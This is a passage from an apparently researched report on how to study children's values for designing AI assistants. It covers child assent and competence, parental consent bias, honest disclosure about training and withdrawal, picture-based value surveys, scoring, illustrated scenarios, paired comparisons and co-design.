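The researcher then checks that the child has understood. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues suggest the teach-back method, in which the child repeats the information in her own words and the researcher corrects any mistakes. If she says, "You're going to tell my mum what I said," the researcher can address this before the first question. Asking "Do you understand?" is a poor check, since a polite child will say yes even if she doesn't.

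The researcher asks for the child's assent only after her parents have consented. The child has to agree actively, and a failure to object does not count. Because she knows that her parents have agreed, the researcher should ask her out of their hearing where possible and explain that their consent does not oblige her to take part. If she refuses, she does not take part. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues think that adults may sometimes be justified in overriding a refusal, for instance when a study could protect a child's future ability to think. A study of values offers her no comparable benefit, so adults do not have that reason to override her refusal.

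A child can stop at any point or skip a question without giving a reason, and still keep whatever small reward the researcher promised. A young child may find it easier to hold up a red card to stop than to interrupt an adult. If a child goes quiet or starts giving one-word answers, the researcher should ask again whether she wants to carry on.

Researchers do not always follow such rules. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues cite parents' reports that up to a third of school-aged children had no part in the decision to join a clinical trial. Other children did not know they were in a study. Some critics reject assent altogether. *Children’s informed signified and voluntary consent to heart surgery* argues that high standards for consent leave children whom adults consider too young with no right to information or involvement, and that assent is a confused substitute. This objection has less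 force when the child's refusal is final, but it applies to a study in which a researcher collects the parent's signature and then starts asking the child questions.

### What a child has to be able to do

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular choice for oneself. Doctors and lawyers usually divide it into four components, which a researcher could check with questions like these:

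| Component | What the child can do | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the information | "What will we do with your answers?" |
| Appreciation | See how it applies to her | "Could anything about this be awkward for you?" |
| Reasoning | Weigh reasons for and against | "What's good about taking part, and what's bad?" |
| Expressing a choice | State a decision | "Do you want to do it?" |

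Weithorn and Campbell's *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982) was an early study of how these abilities develop. They gave hypothetical treatment dilemmas to 96 people, 24 each at ages 9, 14, 18 and 21, and scored the answers against four legal standards of competence. The 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood and reasoned about the information less well, yet they chose treatments just as sensibly. So a sensible answer is poor evidence that a child has understood the question. The groups were small, and the participants were healthy, middle-class and highly intelligent, which probably raised the younger ones' scores.

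Three decades later, Dutch researchers tested children who had a real decision to make. *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR)* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2014) covered 161 hospital patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible to join a clinical study. The team used the MacCAT-CR, a 15-to-20-minute interview that covers all four components, and simplified its wording for children. The results agreed fairly well with the judgments of experts who knew the four criteria, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

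Children under 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, and those over 11.2 probably were. The best single cutoff was 10.4 years, which would have admitted 81% of the competent children and excluded 84% of the others. In the sample of 100 competent and 61 incompetent children, a strict limit at that age would have wrongly excluded 19 children and wrongly admitted about ten.

*Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* (2015) examined what else affected competence in the same sample. Age explained about 56% of the variation and intelligence another 13%. With these accounted for, the risk and complexity of the clinical study made little difference. Of the 61 children the experts judged incompetent, parents considered 33 able to make a well-considered decision. Researchers therefore shouldn't skip the competence assessment because a parent says a child is very mature.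 The team also wanted the age limits replicated in a new sample before anyone treated them as settled.

The capacity to make a decision in a quiet interview is only part of maturity. In *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Colombia, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. They measured cognitive capacity with tests of memory and verbal fluency. They also measured psychosocial maturity, which is roughly the ability to restrain oneself when something is exciting, risky or upsetting, using indicators such as resistance to peer pressure, willingness to wait for a larger reward and behaviour in a gambling game.

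Cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and then levelled off in every country but Jordan. Psychosocial maturity kept rising past 18 in the sample as a whole, although the researchers found no significant age pattern for it in Jordan or Kenya. They compared people of different ages at one time, so some of the differences could reflect generation rather than age. They recommend two legal age limits, one at perhaps 16 for decisions made calmly and another at 18 or later for decisions made under pressure.

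### Whether the findings apply to chatbots

None of these studies asked anyone to decide about a chatbot, and a gambling game in a laboratory is not much like falling out with a best friend. A child in hospital has an adult explaining a procedure that she can picture, but training a language model is much harder to picture. A twelve-year-old who can explain what a blood test is for may have no idea what it means for a company to train on her answers. She also talks to a chatbot alone, often late at night, with nobody checking whether she has understood.

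The objection is a good one, but it applies much more to using a chatbot than to joining a study about one. In *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) class research participation as a calm decision, because the child gets an explanation, has time to think and can talk to her parents. A well-run value study offers the same conditions. Hein and colleagues also suggest that a child who can decide calmly about research may cope less well with stressful dealings with other children, and a girl typing to a chatbot about a quarrel is in that situation. Their age limits are therefore some guide to who can agree to be interviewed, but they are not evidence that an eleven-year-old can judge what to confide in an assistant.

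A little evidence suggests that the age limits hold for more than one kind of choice. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent* describes a pilot with children who were deciding about predictive genetic tests. Those aged 10.0 and under were probably not competent and those over 11.8 very likely were, which is close to the results for clinical research. But the pilot had only 17 participants, and they too were making a medical decision. For AI training, researchers can't do much better at present than use the published ages as a first guess and check each child's understanding with teach-back.

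The gap between calm and heated decisions also affects when to ask. If a girl is in the middle of a conversation about her friend, a company should wait until another day to invite her to join a study, even though a pop-up would be easy and she might well accept.

Hein and colleagues also worry that a child may reason well from values she will later abandon, and then regret her decision. This is a reason for caution in a medical trial. In a value study, however, researchers want to learn what she values now, so it is better to record her age with her answers and ask again in a few years.

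### Judging each child separately

Any fixed age will be wrong for some children. English law offers an alternative that arose from a dispute about contraception. In 1980 the health department issued guidance that allowed doctors to prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without their parents' consent in exceptional cases. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five daughters, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. The House of Lords rejected her claim by three votes to two in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985).

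Lord Scarman, one of the majority, held that a parent's right to decide on medical treatment for a child under 16 ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence "to understand fully what is proposed". Lawyers call such a child *Gillick competent*. To consent to contraception, a girl would have to understand the medical advice and the moral and family questions it raised, including how it might affect her relationship with her parents. The doctor would normally have to try to persuade her to involve them first.

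Scarman rejected a fixed age because it would impose limits on growing up "where nature knows only a continuous process". He accepted that the result would be less certain, and left Parliament free to set an age if it wanted one. The test depends on the decision, so the same child can pass it for one and fail it for another, as the British government confirmed in a written answer to the House of Lords, *HL Deb 04 November 2002 vol 640 c56WA*. A thirteen-year-old might fully understand what it means to answer ten questions about friendship, but not what it means to let a company keep recordings of her voice indefinitely. The case was about medical treatment, so researchers who use the test in a value study are borrowing the idea and cannot claim its legal authority.

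Case-by-case judgments of competence also depend on who makes them. Hein and colleagues cite evidence that doctors tend to find a child competent when they agree with her decision. In a small study by Koelch and colleagues, described in *Medical staff’s sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients*, clinicians considered all 12 children competent, but all 12 were classed as incompetent on the MacCAT-CR, a structured interview. The children were aged 7 to 12 and had attention or behaviour disorders, so the result may not be typical. Still, a researcher who is short of participants has a motive to be as generous as those clinicians. Using a structured interview reduces this problem but takes time. At 15 to 20 minutes each, assessing 1,000 children would take between 250 and 330 hours, not including any questions about their values.

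Hein and colleagues propose a compromise for clinical research. Both child and parent give full consent from age 12 until the child can legally consent alone. A professional individually assesses children between 10 and 12, and any older child whose capacity to consent is in doubt. This approach would suit most studies of children's values, with parental consent and the child's assent for those under 10. The Netherlands already requires both signatures from age 12, and evaluations there found that disagreement between parent and child was not a concern.

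The case for requiring a parent's signature is much weaker at 16. By that age, most people reason about as well as adults when they are calm, and joining a study about chatbots is not very risky. Sweden did not require parental consent for participants over 15 in the research by Icenogle and colleagues. Where the law allows it, a sixteen-year-old's own consent should be enough, particularly when the study is about things she would rather not tell her parents.

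### How parental consent changes the sample

Researchers who work in schools use either *active* parental consent, where a child takes part only if a parent returns a signed form, or *passive* consent, where the child takes part unless a parent objects. The choice greatly affects who ends up in the study. In *Parental Consent Procedures*, researchers recruiting American ninth-graders, who are about 14, for a school alcohol programme got 91.8% of the students with passive consent and 30.4% with active consent. *Bias in student survey findings from active parental consent procedures* describes a survey in Perth, covering bullying, that had active consent for only 35% of its 3,496 students.

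Students who are missing from studies that require active parental consent differ from those who take part. Liu, Cox and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Requiring Parental Consent for Research on Adolescents' Risk Behaviors*, combined 15 studies with 104,074 children. Samples with active consent had more girls, younger participants and fewer African Americans, and the students in them reported less substance use. The size of the bias varies, and White, Hill and Effendi (2004), in *How Does Active Parental Consent Influence the Findings of Drug-Use Surveys*, found only a small one in Australian schools.

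These studies are mostly about drugs and alcohol, but the same thing could easily happen with the quarrel. Suppose a researcher invites 1,000 twelve-year-olds to say whether an assistant should tell a parent that a child has fallen out with a friend. Parents return 300 signed forms. Of those children, 180 (60%) say the assistant should tell. Among the 700 whose parents refused or never replied, only 280 (40%) would have said so. The researcher reports that most twelve-year-olds want the assistant to tell, but the true figure is 460 out of 1,000, or 46%.

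The error in such a survey is

$$\text{error}=(1-r)\,(p_c-p_n)$$

where $r$ is the share of children whose parents consent, $p_c$ is the share of those children who say "tell", and $p_n$ is the share who would say it among the rest. Here that is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percentage points. The number of children invited does not appear in the formula. If the researcher invited 10,000 and got 3,000 forms back from the same mix of families, she would report 60% again, only with more confidence.

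The numbers are invented, and the real error could be in the opposite direction. Parents whose children trust them with everything may be more willing to sign consent forms, but very protective parents may also be more likely to refuse. Adjusting for age and sex will not help much if the difference comes from trust at home.

Getting more forms back does help. *Active Parental Consent in School-Based Research* (Esbensen, Melde and colleagues, 2008) reports active consent for 79% of more than 4,500 middle-school students in seven American cities. At that rate, a 20-point difference between students with and without consent would produce an error of about four points. *Innovative Strategies for Increasing Active Parental Consent in School-Based Drug Education Research* reports a response from 77% of parents in 12 large inner-city schools. Many missing forms probably never reached a parent, so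 reminders are reasonable, but a parent who has said no should not be asked again.

The form could also ask every parent, including those who refuse, whether they would want an assistant to tell them about a quarrel. If parents who refuse answer very differently from those who consent, their children may differ too. Passive consent would bring in still more families, but it would include children whose parents never opened the letter and so never agreed. That is hard to justify when the answers will help train a commercial product.

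### What to tell children about training and privacy

A child who agrees to "help teach a computer" needs to know how her answers will be used. In a project like Collective Constitutional AI, participants' votes affect the model only through a list of principles. If a company instead trains a model directly on what children wrote, the model can sometimes reproduce pieces of their writing. A child should know which of these she is agreeing to. She should also know that the assistant may not do what she says, because other children will disagree with her and adults will make the final decision.

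Whether a child can take her answers back depends on when she asks. A researcher can easily delete a written answer from a file and recalculate a survey result without it. Once a company has trained a model on her answers, it can't simply find and remove them, because training spreads the influence of each example across a huge number of numerical settings. The company could retrain the model without her answers, which is expensive, or try one of the "unlearning" techniques that researchers are developing, though it is hard to verify that these have worked. So it would be false to promise that she can withdraw at any time. It is better to set a deadline before training begins and tell her, "You can take your answers back until 1 June. After that the computer will have learned from everyone's answers, and we can't take yours out."

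The child also needs to know whether her parents will see her answers. The guidance that Gillick challenged warned that some under-16s might not seek advice if doctors stopped keeping their confidences. In a value study, a child is more likely to take part but say what her mother would like to read. A sensible twelve-year-old who is asked whether an assistant should tell her mother things will say yes if her mother will see the answer. So the consent form should tell parents that they will not see individual answers. Some parents will refuse for that reason, which adds to the sampling problem, but honest answers from fewer children are more useful than guarded answers from all of them.

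Researchers should not promise children complete secrecy. If a child reveals that someone is hurting her, an adult has to act, and she should know this before she starts. A researcher could say, "I won't tell your parents what you say unless I think you or someone else could get badly hurt." The researcher should also say whom she would tell, since the danger may be at home. Published quotations can also identify a child. A father who reads about a twelve-year-old who fell out with her friend over a school play may recognise his own daughter.

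Protecting a child's privacy can make it harder to honour the right to withdraw. If researchers remove everything that links answers to a child, parents cannot obtain their child's answers, but nobody can find them to delete them either. One solution is to give each family a random code that lets them delete the answers but not read them. A parent would have to keep the code for a seven-year-old and could use it to withdraw her from the study, but a sixteen-year-old should keep it herself.

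## Asking children directly what they value

Most seven-year-olds can't answer the question "What are your values?", and many adults would struggle with it too. Psychologists usually start instead from a fixed list of values and ask people how much each one matters to them. The most widely used list comes from Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who set out his theory of basic human values in 1992.

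### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz sorted the values that people around the world recognise into ten kinds, each with its own goal. The captions in the last column come from a picture survey that other researchers later built for children.

| Group | Value | What the person wants | Caption for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The good of all people and of nature | "to make friends with strangers" |
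| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The good of the people close to them | "to help others" |
| Conservation | Tradition | To keep the customs of a culture or religion | "to think of God" |
| Conservation | Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking rules | "to observe the rules" |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | "to be safe" |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and things | "to be rich and powerful" |
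| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by other people's standards | "to be best" |
| Openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure | "to enjoy life" |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | "to do exciting things" |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | To think and act independently | "to discover new things" |

The order of the rows is part of the theory. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, and the last row is next to the first, so the ten form a circle. A boy who cares about keeping the rules will probably care about safety too, because the same behaviour often serves both. Excitement is on the far side of the circle, because it's hard to have an adventure while avoiding every risk. Self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement, and conservation is opposite openness to change. Hedonism borders on self-enhancement, and some researchers place it between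 self-enhancement and openness to change.

The theory also predicts how values change. In *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood*, Döring, Schwartz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people whose attention was drawn to self-transcendence values then rated those values as more important and power and achievement as less important. The values at right angles to these on the circle did not change in importance. Researchers have found the circular pattern in more than 300 samples of adults from around the world. Adults in most countries also rank benevolence, self-direction and universalism near the top and power near the bottom.

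### Why the adult questionnaire fails below about ten

Researchers often measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ, which describes a series of people and asks "How much like you is this person?" One portrait is of someone who believes everyone in the world should have equal treatment and opportunities. Someone who answers "very much like me" scores high on universalism.

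To answer, a child has to read the portrait, imagine the person, work out what that person cares about, compare that with herself and choose a point on a six-point scale. Döring and colleagues consider this too hard for children under about ten, because it requires reading and abstract thinking about personality. Harro's 2015 master's thesis on Estonian pupils, *Eesti põhikooli laste väärtused kahe uurimismeetodi võrdluses*, cites earlier tests in which even 10-to-12-year-olds did not know several of the words and found the portraits too abstract, because the portraits described what people liked rather than what they did.

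Younger children think more easily about objects and actions than about motives, but by the early school years they begin to see that different actions can share a motive. A child may understand, for example, that sharing biscuits with a hungry classmate and helping a teacher tidy up are both ways of being helpful. A survey can therefore show her an action and describe the motive in a few words.

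### The picture survey, step by step

Anna Döring and colleagues asked children directly what they value in 2010, using the Picture-Based Value Survey for Children (PBVS-C). It has twenty pictures of a main character doing something, two for each value. For conformity, the character waits at a red traffic light, and for security, the character wears a helmet on a bicycle. A short caption tells the child which aspect of each picture matters, so that she doesn't choose the helmet picture because she likes bicycles.

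The researcher asks the children to think about how they would like to be in their lives. Each child then sorts the pictures by importance into five rows. Two pictures go in the row for "very important", four in the next, eight in the middle, four in the row for "not important" and two in the row for "not at all important" (Döring, 2018, *Measuring children's values from around the world*). Children usually start with the two extremes, which are easier to choose, and put the remaining pictures in the middle. A whole class can finish within one lesson.

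Before using the survey in a new country, researchers show the pictures to a group of local children and ask what is happening, why the character is doing it and what matters to the character. An adult who knows Schwartz's theory but has never seen the pictures then uses only the children's answers to work out what each picture shows and which value it represents. In Brazil this test failed for a picture of children from different countries holding hands. Brazilian children, who live in a multi-ethnic society, thought the differences in appearance were differences in age and wondered why somebody was wearing pyjamas. The adult guessed benevolence instead of universalism, so the team added a globe to the picture.

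Other changes were simpler. The cross on a first-aid kit became a Star of David in Israel and a crescent in Turkey. In France, which keeps religion out of its state schools, the caption "to think of God" became "to practise a religion". In Estonia, the picture for "to think of God", a figure kneeling at an altar, puzzled some children and made others laugh, so researchers replaced it with one about keeping the country's customs.

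### Scoring one child's sort

Suppose a nine-year-old named Mia has sorted her pictures. Each picture in the top row gets 5 points and each in the bottom row gets 1. Her score for a value is the average points for its two pictures.

| Value | First picture | Second picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Universalism | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
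| Self-direction | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Stimulation | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Tradition | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Conformity | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Achievement | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Power | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Mia ranks benevolence first and security second. Her average scores in the four groups of values are 4.0 for self-transcendence, 3.3 for openness to change, 3.0 for conservation and 1.5 for self-enhancement.

Her scores do not show how much she cares about any of this, because the number of places in each row is fixed. Every child's pictures add up to the same total:

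$$2\times5+4\times4+8\times3+4\times2+2\times1=60$$

Her ten value scores therefore always add up to 30. Suppose we could measure how strongly children hold each value on a scale from 0 to 100. Mia might be at 95 for benevolence and 60 for power, and her classmate Leo at 40 and 5. If they put the pictures in the same order, both get 4.5 for benevolence and 1.5 for power, even though Mia cares more about power than Leo does about benevolence.

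Psychologists call such scores *ipsative*, meaning that they compare a person's values only with one another. A company can conclude from Mia's scores that she puts helping above winning, but not that she holds benevolence more strongly than a child who scored 3.5, or that she would give up much for it.

The fixed total also makes the scores tend to oppose each other whatever the child thinks, because a child who moves one picture up has to move another down. If ten scores have a fixed total and vary equally between children, the average correlation between pairs of scores must be −1/9. The answer format therefore creates some of the conflict between values in PBVS-C data.

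*Validation of Schwartz's human values scale in Spanish children* (Álvaro, Pascual Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) used ratings instead of a forced sort. In Madrid, 411 children aged 6 to 12 saw the same kind of pictures one at a time and rated each value from one to five stars, so a child could give everything five. Many nearly did, and the average was 4.68 for self-transcendence, 4.50 for openness to change and 4.08 for conservation. Only self-enhancement was much lower, at 2.93. Ratings can in principle show how strongly a child holds a value, but they hardly distinguish one child from another when almost everyone says that kindness is very important. They are also more easily skewed than a forced sort by children who say yes to whatever an adult proposes.

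### Whether children's values form the same circle

Döring and colleagues gave the picture survey to 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand. To see whether the children's values formed Schwartz's circle, they used multidimensional scaling, a technique that turns correlations into a map. If children who rank one picture high also tend to rank another high, the two pictures end up close together. A measure called Stress-1 shows how badly the map fits:

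$$\text{Stress-1}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between pictures *i* and *j* on the map, and $\hat d_{ij}$ is the distance that would match their correlation. A perfect map scores 0, and random answers to twenty pictures give about 0.30. The maps for the six countries scored between 0.154 (Poland) and 0.234 (the United States). On the combined map, straight lines could divide the pictures into Schwartz's four groups, in the order he predicted.

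The method is somewhat biased toward the theory. The program started with each picture where the theory predicts it, which prevents some bad maps but also makes the final map more likely to resemble the theory. The forced sort itself creates some opposition between values. But the Madrid children rated each picture freely, and their map still had the four groups, with a Stress-1 of 0.152, so the broad pattern is probably real.

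Children also resembled adults in what they put first. Self-transcendence had the highest average in five of the six countries, with openness to change slightly ahead in New Zealand, and self-enhancement came last in all six. Girls rated self-transcendence higher than boys did (3.81 to 3.50 in Italy, for example). Studies that require a signed parental form tend to end up with more girls, so a researcher who doesn't correct for this will overstate how much children as a whole care about helping others.

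None of the six samples was nationally representative. The American sample was 63 children at private schools in one Pennsylvania town, and the New Zealand sample was 83 children from mostly well-off families at a school in Wellington. Döring and colleagues call the results from these two countries tentative. The American sample included only nine girls and four boys aged nine, so a company would learn almost nothing from it about what American nine-year-olds value.

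### Merged values and pictures that don't fit

Children's answers separate the four broad groups of values more clearly than the ten individual values. In the six-country study, the pictures for conformity and security formed one region. An earlier Polish study of 207 children aged 7 to 9 found only six distinct kinds of value, with achievement merged into power and benevolence into tradition. In Madrid, achievement overlapped heavily with power, and benevolence with universalism. Answers to the conservation pictures were also inconsistent there, with an alpha of only 0.45. Alpha measures how consistently a set of questions picks out the same thing, and researchers usually hope for 0.7 or more. Ranking ten separate values for a group of eight-year-olds therefore requires more precision than the survey provides.

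Harro gave the survey to 335 Estonian pupils and found that several pictures measured the intended values poorly. The picture about making friends with strangers was meant to measure universalism, but it grouped with adventure on the children's map, perhaps because they understood it as something daring. "To be the same as others" was meant to measure conformity, but pupils' answers to it were only weakly related to their answers about following rules. Some pupils wanted more spaces in the top or bottom rows, and others wanted pictures about health and family. Without a picture of family life, the survey is poorly suited to showing what a girl thinks her mother should know.

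Harro also gave the adult questionnaire to 88 of the older pupils. Their answers to the portrait and the picture about protecting nature had a correlation of 0.58, but for the pair about enjoying life it was only 0.07. She concluded that each survey works alone but that researchers can't switch between them to track how someone's values change. This is a problem for anyone who surveys a child at nine and again at fourteen. The best solution may be to use both surveys at ten or eleven, when most children can manage either, to see how far the results differ.

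The six-country study had a similar result, which is relevant to the quarrel. Among its oldest children, the two surveys agreed fairly well about self-enhancement, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.73. For self-transcendence, which includes caring about friends and family, the correlations ranged from 0.14 in Bulgaria to 0.58 in Germany.

### How far to trust a single child's ranking

In *A Multilingual App for Studying Children's Developing Values*, Maslamani, Daniel and colleagues tested the survey on younger children with an app that reads the captions aloud. They split the twenty pictures into two sets of ten, each with one picture per value, so that five-year-olds had fewer to compare at once. In the main study, 400 children aged 5 to 12 used the app, half in Arabic and half in Hebrew.

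Each child ranked the ten values twice, with different pictures each time, so the researchers could check whether the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.18. It rose from 0.12 at ages 5 and 6 to 0.24 at ages 9 and 10, and did not rise further at ages 11 and 12.

Averaging the two rankings raises the reliability to 2 × 0.18 / (1 + 0.18), or about 0.31, by the standard formula for combining two halves of a test. That is still low, and it overstates how well the survey measures one particular child's values. Most children rank benevolence above power, so two rankings would agree to some extent even if they came from different children. The pictures may be part of the problem, because being rich and being a leader both represent power but may not appeal to the same child. Researchers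 should use the survey to describe groups. An assistant that changed its behaviour towards Mia because of her own sort would mostly be responding to noise.

It works better as a description of groups. Both language groups ranked benevolence well above power, and both maps showed the four broad groups of values. The Arabic-speaking children ranked tradition first, while the Hebrew-speaking children ranked benevolence first and tradition ninth. That difference is hard to interpret because one of the tradition pictures did not work as expected among the Arabic speakers, and because the researchers recruited the two groups differently. All the Hebrew speakers took part online, but 122 of the 200 Arabic speakers took part at a school in East Jerusalem where most pupils came from poor families.

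Maslamani and colleagues say that earlier studies which followed children over time found their values fairly stable, and more so as the children got older. They also cite work in which children aged 5 to 12 who gave more importance to self-transcendence were more willing to share with another child, so the rankings are related to behaviour. As children get older, openness to change tends to gain importance and conservation to lose it, both in the six-country study and in Madrid. The findings on self-transcendence are mixed. Older children in Madrid gave it less importance than younger ones did, a Polish study of 801 children found the opposite, and the six-country study found no connection with age.

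### Puppets for preschoolers

The app's results at age five are weak, perhaps because sorting is the wrong task at that age. The map for the 49 five-year-olds had a Stress-1 of 0.306, slightly worse than random answers would give. Removing one misplaced achievement picture lowered it to 0.285, just under the limit for nineteen pictures.

Cieciuch, Hulak and colleagues (2011), in *Circular Structure of Values in Preschool Children*, used a puppet interview with 60 Polish children aged 4 to 6. Two toy bears, Dyzio and Zyzio, identical except for the colour of their ribbons, said opposite things, and the child pointed to the one more like herself. In a practice question, one bear liked winter and the other liked summer. In the real questions, one bear wanted more sweets than any other child, while the other was happy if everyone got the same. One liked choosing its own clothes, and the other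 preferred its parents to choose them. The researchers excluded any child who kept picking the same bear whatever it said.

The map of the answers showed Schwartz's four groups of values. But each question already set one value against its supposed opposite, so a child who chose sharing had to reject getting the most. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether preschoolers feel a conflict between the two. The researchers also dropped four of their 23 questions from the reported map after seeing that they fell in the wrong place. The study included only 60 children from two preschools, one of them Catholic. It shows that four-year-olds can take part in such an interview, but researchers would need another sample to confirm the circular arrangement of values.

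### From a ranking to an instruction

Even a perfect ranking of a girl's values would not be enough for an assistant to work out what to do when she has fallen out with her friend. Suppose she ranks benevolence first. She may think the assistant should tell her mother, who would want to help, or that it should keep quiet, because telling would betray something her friend said in confidence. Another girl with the same ranking might want to spare her mother the worry. All three reasons are kind, and children with any of them could get the same score on the survey.

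The picture survey also measures how children would like to be in their own lives, which is different from how a machine should treat them. For example, a child who values adventure most may still want a cautious assistant, and one who wants to follow the rules may dislike an assistant that enforces them. To turn values into instructions for an assistant, researchers have to ask children how it should behave in a particular case, which they can do with illustrated scenarios, paired comparisons or co-design.

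### Illustrated scenarios

In a scenario interview, the researcher tells a child a short story in pictures and asks what should happen next. The pictures might show two girls arguing in the playground, then one of them at home typing to a computer helper, and then the helper's reply left blank. The researcher first asks the child to retell the story, because an answer is useless if the child thinks the helper is the girl's teacher. The researcher then asks what the helper should do and why.

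The researcher learns the most by changing one detail at a time. The girl might ask the helper not to tell anyone, the friend might have been hitting her, or her mother might get angry easily. A child who says "don't tell" until she hears about the hitting has shown where she draws the line between private business and danger. The researcher can also ask whether telling would be all right if the girl's parents had made a rule about it. This is a version of the question psychologists use to separate moral rules from conventions.

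Surveys of teens have often left out such details, which a story can include so that everyone considers the same case. The Family Online Safety Institute's question about warning parents, for example, didn't define "concerning", so one teen may have thought of suicide and another of cheating in an exam.

Researchers who use picture stories learn only about the cases they draw, and the number of cases grows quickly with each detail they vary. Three details with two versions each make eight stories. If each child can concentrate on four, 200 children give 100 answers per story, for a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Getting the same precision separately for seven-, twelve- and sixteen-year-olds takes 600 participants. At twenty minutes each, that is 200 hours of interviews, plus the time to analyse the children's reasons. A child who says what the girl in the picture would want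 may also want something different herself when her own friend and mother are involved.

### Paired comparisons

Researchers can also show a child two possible replies and ask which is better. For the quarrel, an assistant might tell the mother at once, ask the girl whether it may tell her mother, help the girl to tell her mother herself, or just listen. Comparing every pair of *n* options takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 questions, which is six for these four replies but 190 for the twenty pictures in the value survey.

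A common way to combine the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

If 75% of children prefer helping the girl to tell her mother over telling the mother at once, the first option's strength is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If 50% choose each, the strengths are equal. These strengths are useful to engineers because companies commonly train language models on people's choices between two replies. They also reflect the size of a majority, which one child's ranking can't do.

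But if half the children insist on telling and the other half insist on secrecy, the model gives both options the same strength, even though no child is indifferent. The method also doesn't show why a child chose an answer. Like the picture survey, it measures only relative preference, so the winner may be the least bad of four options that the child dislikes. A "neither is OK" button partly solves this problem. Researchers should also check for loops, where a child prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An occasional loop is normal, but a child who produces many has probably stopped paying attention or never understood the task.

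### Co-design

Adults come up with the options in scenarios and comparisons, whereas in co-design children help invent them. The American researcher Allison Druin developed an influential version in which children work with adults over time as design partners, instead of only testing what adults have already made.

For *Examining the Values Reflected by Children during AI Problem Formulation* (2023), Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues ran such a session with five adults and five children, the oldest aged 13. They asked the children to imagine a "teachable machine", an AI system that its user trains. Each child worked with an adult on a storyboard on a large sheet of paper. It showed where someone would use the machine, what information it would take in, what it would do, how it might go wrong and how the user could correct it. The children then presented their machines to the group.

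One girl designed a bracelet to keep cheerleaders safe by warning people to get off the mat. A boy invented a machine that detects emotions, tries to relieve sadness or anger, and rewards happiness. Across the designs, the children expected machines to understand a user's relationships before making decisions. They thought people could correct errors by giving a machine more data or anticipating cases in which it should not act.

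Two researchers then matched the designs to the psychologist Milton Rokeach's list of 36 values. All the designs reflected capability, logic, helpfulness and responsibility, and some reflected family security or inner harmony. The first four are not very informative, because a child asked to design a useful machine will design one that is capable and helpful. Family is more interesting, because it came up unprompted and Estonian pupils had missed it in the picture survey. But adults chose all these labels, and the paper doesn't report asking the children whether the labels fitted.

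The boy's emotion detector nearly fits the case of the girl and her quarrel. It would notice that she was sad and try to help, but the published account leaves out whether it would tell anyone else. A researcher would learn more about assistants by asking him that than from the label "inner harmony". Machines that understand relationships also raise a privacy problem that the children may not have considered. To know which friend matters most to a girl, an assistant has to collect a good deal of personal information about her and the friend.

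Co-design takes a lot of adult time and involves very few children. These five belonged to a university design team and had already experimented with teachable machines, so they were not typical. Researchers can't use their answers to estimate what share of children want a particular thing. But the children can suggest replies that no adult had thought of, such as the assistant offering to help write a message to the friend without involving parents. Co-design is therefore most useful at the start of a project. Researchers can turn the children's ideas into scenarios, use the interviews to find out which details change children's minds, and then give a larger sample a short set of comparisons.

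### Matching the method to the age

The age ranges below are approximate, and a child who reads poorly may need a method from the row above the one for their age. Cieciuch and colleagues tested their puppet method only for general values, so researchers would need to pilot it before using it to ask preschoolers about an AI assistant.

| Age | To learn about general values | To learn what an assistant should do | Main weakness |
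|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | Puppet interview; from age 5, ten pictures at a time with spoken captions | Two puppets that disagree about one simple story | Very small samples, and answers that may change with the pictures |
| 7–9 | PBVS-C, with an adult or an app reading the captions aloud | Illustrated scenarios, then a few pairs of pictured replies | Similar values merge, and one child's ranking is unreliable |
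| 10–12 | PBVS-C, with the Portrait Values Questionnaire alongside it for children who read well | Scenarios with changed details; paired comparisons; co-design | Scores from the two surveys are not interchangeable |
| 13–17 | Portrait Values Questionnaire | Written scenarios; comparisons of realistic replies; co-design | Averages can hide sharp disagreement |

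## Keeping the question from shaping the answer

Puppets, picture stories and paired comparisons all need someone to ask the questions, and a child can often tell which answer that person would like. If an interviewer shows a seven-year-old the story of the two girls who have quarrelled and asks, "The helper should tell her mum, shouldn't it?", the child may say yes because the interviewer seems to want that answer.

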